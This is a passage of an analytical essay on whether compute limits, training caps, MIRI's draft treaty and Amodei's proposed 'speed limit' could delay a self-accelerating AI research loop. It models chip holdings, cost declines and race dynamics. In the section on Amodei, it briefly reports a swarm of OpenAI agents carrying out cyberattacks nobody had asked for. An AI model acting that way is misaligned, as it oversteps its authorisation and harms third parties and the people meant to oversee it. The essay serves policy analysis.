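Chinese developers, which make most of the best public models, have much less computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because export controls leave it with weaker chips. The US acquired 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. China's 10% would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, which Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek share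 with every other user in China.

Huawei has announced that its Ascend chips support K3.1 Pro, so the model can run without Nvidia hardware. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Renting chips from American companies is an uncertain alternative. Oracle has reportedly cancelled a $7 billion chip lease with Tencent under US pressure, according to a TechNode headline.

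Companies own most of the chips, so national totals are a poor guide to how much computing power a government could use for a research loop. A government could take over private capacity or build its own. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Large states could afford that, but buying the chips and supplying the power would take time.

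The table applies the earlier estimates to different amounts of hardware. Each column assumes that all of the chips do that one job.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Agents using K3.1 Pro | Experiments a year at a thousandth of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users in China | About 4 million | 80 million | 1 million |
| Anthropic | About 1.5 million | 29 million | 380,000 |
| A group spending $26 million a year | 1,000 | 19,000 | 250 |
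| A group with one server | 8 | 150 | 2 |

Anthropic also has to serve its customers, so it can use only part of its capacity for research. The agent figures are optimistic for every row. Even so, the group with 1,000 chips could have 76 agents for every experiment it can run in a year, so it would be short of experiments rather than researchers.

### How falling costs change the picture

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in one year and $6,000 in two.

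Costs fall about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the 13-fold average on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Research is more open-ended, and a commenter on the shorter article argued that the cost of finished, open-ended work falls more slowly because it also includes retries, checking and human approval.

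Prices can also fall because companies compete harder or accept losses, but this doesn't give chip owners any more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the underlying compute cost falls at least fourfold a year, because hardware improves about 1.5-fold and software becomes about three times as efficient. Someone who keeps the same chips gets only the software gain. If someone trains and releases a more efficient model, a thousand chips that support 19,000 agents today would support about 57,000 of the same ability in a year.

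New hardware may help agents more than raw computing power suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Li's index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which the simple estimate for K3.1 Pro left out.

A leading laboratory has roughly a thousand times as much computing power as a group with a thousand chips. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, work that now takes a million chips would cost a thousandth as much in about 2.7 years. It would take five years if costs fell fourfold a year, and a little over six if they fell threefold a year on the same chips.

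Training also becomes more efficient over time. If its efficiency triples each year, the four-year pretraining run on a thousand chips would take about 16 months if it started a year from now, and about five months if it started in two years. A shortage of computing power would therefore delay a small group's loop but not prevent it. However, the laboratories benefit from the same progress, and more efficient training does not help a group whose research requires experiments at the scale of the latest frontier models.

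### Who could run a serious loop

A serious loop would have to run agents, test many ideas and train successor models. As a rough guide, 10,000 chips at $3 an hour cost about $260 million a year. They could pretrain a model the size of K3.1 Pro in just under five months, or run about 2,500 experiments at a thousandth of that scale in a year. With 100,000 chips, at about $2.6 billion a year, a developer could do both and have most of its computing power left for agents and post-training.

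The leading US laboratories, the largest cloud companies, the biggest Chinese technology companies and the US and Chinese governments could assemble that much computing power. A few other wealthy states probably could too. Moonshot must have had access to a large cluster to pretrain Kimi K3, and it has staff who know how to use one.

A start-up or research institute with a thousand chips and good researchers could run a narrower loop, improving harnesses, low-level code and post-training. Its progress would depend on σ and on how well its small experiments predicted large ones. Nobody has measured either reliably. A group with one server could contribute ideas and test a few of them. Many such groups could pool their results, as in Burtsev's open network, but someone with a large cluster would still have to run the large experiments.

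The leading US laboratories gain little from public weights because they have stronger models of their own. Public weights matter most to organisations that have tens of thousands of chips and capable researchers but no frontier model. These organisations are far fewer than the people who can download K3.1 Pro, and would be easier for a regulator to find by monitoring chips.

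## What limits on frontier training would and would not stop

A regulator that could find every large stock of chips would still have to decide what their owners may do with them. The most obvious option is to limit the training of new models. The effect of such a limit would depend on how capable a model must be to automate AI research and on who accepts the limit, because a research loop also needs existing models, experiments and new ideas.

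| Situation | Effect of a limit on frontier training alone |
|---|---|
| The threshold is above every existing model, and every capable developer complies | Prevents an explosion unless better algorithms carry permitted models over the threshold, in which case it delays one |
| The threshold is above every existing model, but open-weight developers do not comply | Delays an explosion until those developers reach the threshold |
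| Post-training or a better harness can lift existing public weights over the threshold | Leaves the start of an explosion mostly untouched |
| A laboratory already has an unreleased model above the threshold | Comes too late to stop an explosion from starting, though a low enough limit could slow it |

### Estimating the delay

To a first approximation, the time left before an explosion can start is:

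time to the threshold = distance to the threshold / rate of progress that remains

Suppose the threshold is 10 points above the best existing model on a capability index. At 15 points a year, developers reach it in 8 months. If restraint cuts the rate to 3 points a year, they need 40 months, so restraint delays the explosion by 32 months.

A temporary limit delays developers by less time than the limit lasts. If the rate falls to 3 points a year for one year and then returns to 15, the remaining 7 points take another 5.6 months. Developers then reach the threshold after 17.6 months instead of 8, so a twelve-month limit delays them by 9.6 months. The delay is shorter if they spend the year buying chips and collecting ideas to use as soon as the limit ends.

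The formula also assumes a steady rate. If each point gained makes progress 10% faster, because better models do more of the research, the 40 months shrink to about 26.

Nobody knows how far AI is from a self-accelerating research loop. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model and predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. The date moves to June 2027 if one assumption changes, about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement has any value in real use.

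### What keeps progress going

Algorithms would keep improving under a cap on training compute. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

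Suppose the index rises by a fixed amount whenever effective training compute doubles. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If operations had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, efficiency would account for about 44% of the progress. Freezing the number of operations would then cut the rate from 15 points a year to 6.6, and the 10 points would take 18 months. To cut the rate to 3 points a year, a regulator would also have to slow efficiency growth from threefold a year to about 1.6-fold.

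A cap on the size of a training run doesn't stop a company from buying more chips and using them to speed up its research, by running more experiments and more AI researchers. World chip capacity grows more than threefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, 3.3 times the research compute makes progress 1.7 times as fast with the same labour, or 3.3 times as fast if AI supplies the labour and that labour grows in proportion to compute. Ideas also get harder to find, which offsets some of this speedup.

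Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Once that expansion is counted, AI itself accounts for less than half of the company's acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%. If this is right, limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

### Four kinds of limit

People who want to slow AI without stopping it often call this "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. The main options for pacing restrict different parts of the loop.

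| Limit on | What it slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Larger base models | Post-training, harnesses, better algorithms |
| All training compute | Large-scale reinforcement learning as well | Harnesses, cheap fine-tuning, better algorithms |
| Use of models for AI research | The supply of AI researchers | Human research, and private use of public weights |
| AI research itself | Better algorithms | Covert work and small experiments |

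A cap on pretraining is the easiest limit to check because a frontier run needs thousands of chips. But it would not have stopped Moonshot from turning Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, because that involved no new pretraining.

A cap on all training would cover that work if regulators counted the training properly. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look like ordinary use. A developer could also split a long programme into short runs that each stay under the cap. Regulators could prevent this by adding up all the training a set of weights has received, but then any fine-tuning of a very large public model would break the limit, however small or harmless.

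Limits on the use of models for AI research target the loop more directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the rule would currently restrict the company to a model about as good as Fable 5. Outsiders could still use K3.1 Pro, a public model that scores higher, and regulators could not easily stop them.

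Limits on research can ban certain topics or cap the computing power companies use for them. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work whose code and outputs they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping research that improves capabilities at 15% of compute.

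A company could evade almost any of these rules by doing forbidden work on chips that nobody checks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to verify how companies use their computing power, even for rules about something else, such as when staff may start using a model.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge that a compute cap slows progress immediately, while a rule about which models may do research has longer-lasting benefits. Leaving politics aside, they would use both.

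### The MIRI draft

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues combines limits on training, chips and research. It is not the first of its kind. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In the MIRI version, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country and would:

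- prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations
- approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations
- prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities
- prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Pretraining a model the size of K3.1 Pro on 40 trillion tokens would take about 25 times the permitted maximum.

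The limits on chips and on training reinforce each other. If each chip performs 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips can perform 10^22 operations in 36 days but would need almost ten years to perform 10^24. A group that evaded inspection could therefore do little large-scale training. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after three years the same 16 chips could match the result of today's 10^24 operations in about four and a half months.

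Scher and colleagues include research restrictions largely for this reason. Without them, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which might be impossible and would be intolerable anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

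Governments would enforce the research rules through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protections. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument has weakened since November 2025, because public models can now test changes to training algorithms on their own. Someone with less expertise might use a good model to do work that once required a specialist.

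The draft is designed for a world in which no AI can yet automate much AI research. If one could, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which would require more invasive measures. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a heavily compressed copy of K3.1 Pro, so the chip limit would not prevent small groups from running it privately. By the last section's optimistic estimate, they could run perhaps 300 agents. But they could run only about four experiments a year at a thousandth of full scale, and each experiment would need approval.

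### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

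The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue to train models but spend more time making them safe. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

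In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation. One is a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

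A company could keep training the new model during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) explains why a similar rule would allow this. If the rule also blocked training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing and accumulate better algorithms to apply all at once when the wait ended.

Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would buy:

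| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
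| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The first and third sources in the table are *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and the other estimates come from members of that project, so the agreement among the estimates is not independent confirmation. The waiting periods have small effects because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is a little too low. Even so, the figure suggests that postponing a run achieves little if the research continues meanwhile.

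A waiting period mainly lengthens each cycle, which in Burtsev's model slows a self-sustaining loop but does not stop it. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, but a control rod can also make a nuclear reaction die away. In the earlier example with six-month cycles, adding a full two months to every cycle would increase the time a gain takes to double from about 23 months to about 30.

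### If everyone complies

Restraint works best if the threshold lies above every existing model and all capable developers comply. An enforced limit on capability would then prevent an explosion for as long as it lasted. A cap on compute is less secure because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Suppose that crossing the threshold takes 100 times as much effective compute as the cap allows. If efficiency tripled each year, developers would cross it in 4.2 years. If AI made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, roughly what Cotra estimates for Anthropic, they would cross it in 20 months. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or limit research too.

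Developers also need a reason to comply with limits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical companies whose technology keeps advancing until they stop. A company with better technology earns more, but advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company that stops cannot restart, but it can keep earning from the technology it already has.

Each company compares the percentage by which further development would raise its profits each year with the yearly rate at which disaster might strike. Suppose, for example, that the profit gain starts at 30% and falls by five percentage points a year, while the disaster rate starts at 5% and rises by five points a year. They meet after two and a half years, at 17.5%. If each company can immediately see whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond that point, because either one can stop knowing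 that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

The result depends on how quickly companies can detect a stop. With good but imperfect monitoring, each company would rather stop second, and the frontier overshoots by an amount roughly proportional to the average detection delay. With very slow monitoring, both companies may keep racing until there is a disaster, even though both would have preferred to stop together.

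Stopping also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is low, the companies always race to disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race. Somewhat better monitoring can then prevent an early stop, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, but fast enough monitoring makes an early stop possible again.

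This supports Amodei's emphasis on embedded evaluators, who could tell each company what the others were doing. But in the model, the risk ends when the leaders stop. If the weights are public, outsiders may continue where the leaders left off, so the leaders would gain less by stopping.

### If open-weight developers do not comply

Suppose no model has reached the threshold yet, and the limits hold back the frontier laboratories but not the developers of public models. The frontier laboratories would have needed 8 months to cover the remaining 10 points. An open-weight developer 5 points behind them would need 12 months to cover 15 points at the same speed. The limits would therefore delay the explosion by only 4 months, the time it takes to close the 5-point gap.

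The delay could be longer because these developers benefit from frontier companies' work. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the US to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. If the open-weight developer slowed to 10 points a year, it would need 18 months, and the delay would be 10 months.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would reach the present frontier in around six months. Under an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere, others might take a couple of years to reach it. Reaching the threshold would take them longer, by an unknown amount.

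Less computing power would also slow the loop once it began. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much computing power as China and argues that this lead is large enough for the US to slow down. In the growth equation with λ = 0.6, a loop with a ninth of the chips runs about 3.7 times more slowly. According to Parrack, the American advantage could shrink if China pooled its computing power while American companies did not, or if export controls failed, and the US could also lose its lead by accident.

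A developer that released a model above the threshold would also undo much of this delay. If the agreement covered only training and not the use of existing models, laboratories with far more chips could download the weights and start a faster loop while still complying.

### If existing public weights are enough

A public model might be below the threshold today but able to reach it through post-training or a better harness. In that case, a cap on pretraining would not prevent an explosion. If these methods added 6 points a year, the model would close a 10-point gap to the threshold in 20 months, even if no one trained a stronger model.

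A cap on all training could stop work on Moonshot's scale if inspectors monitored large clusters. It would probably miss a cheap fine-tuning run, and it would not cover rewriting a harness, which involves no training. To stop either, regulators would have to restrict how people use existing weights, and enforcing that on a small private server is impractical. Regulators could still restrict the owners of large clusters, so chip controls might delay or slow a loop that a training limit could not prevent.

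The leading laboratories would probably start a self-accelerating loop first, because they could apply the same methods to stronger models, with more chips and better staff. If they accepted a limit only on new pretraining, they could still start the loop while complying with it.

### If a laboratory has already crossed the threshold

An unreleased model may already be good enough to run a self-accelerating loop. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but its assessment does not cover other companies' private models or rule out a loop that still needs a few skilled people.

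A cap at the size of today's largest training runs would hardly interfere with such a loop. The laboratory could train each successor with the same computing power and better software, and progress would still accelerate if r were above 1.

A much lower cap, such as the MIRI limit, would delay pretraining. Algorithms would have to become 25 times as efficient before a permitted pretraining run could match one for a model the size of K3.1 Pro. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take nearly three years, or about 14 months if AI made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The laboratory could avoid this delay by post-training the model it already had, unless the cap also covered post-training.

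A waiting period would not remove a model whose waiting period had already ended. A freeze, one of the options Lifland and Dean discuss, would forbid using any model above a chosen capability level to do AI research. This could prevent the loop from starting even though the model existed, but auditors would need to see how the laboratory used it. Embedded evaluators could do this at a willing company, but probably not at a secret government project.

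### The dispute over training limits

The best argument for relying on training limits is that they target the most visible and expensive part of the loop. A laboratory that cannot train larger models has to depend on harnesses, post-training and more efficient algorithms. It also cannot check whether ideas that work on small models work on much larger ones, so algorithmic progress might slow sharply. Public models have poor research judgement, and no one has yet shown a cheap way to fix this. A training limit would also let people keep using AI for ordinary work.

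Critics can reply that a laboratory that trains less can use the freed chips to run more experiments and more AI researchers. K3.1 Pro shows how far post-training can improve a model without new pretraining, and postponing one training run by six weeks causes a modelled delay of only a few days. But that estimate is weak evidence for the effect of a lasting cap, because the developer still gets its larger model six weeks later.

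Relying on training limits is hardest to justify if existing models can already do much of the research. Scher and colleagues argue that capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if only one is limited, the other can still improve. Lifland would go further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

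Amodei replies that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. Limits on research would interfere with ordinary science, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect ideas. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the powers involved, but they reply that the ban would be narrow. They also argue that racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian control, because a handful of people could end up controlling it.

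Part of this dispute depends on how fast algorithms would improve if nobody could train larger models. A hundredfold gap to the threshold would close in about four years if algorithms improved threefold a year, but would take more than eleven years at 1.5-fold. The historical record doesn't show which rate is more realistic under such a limit, because the largest training runs have kept growing throughout it.
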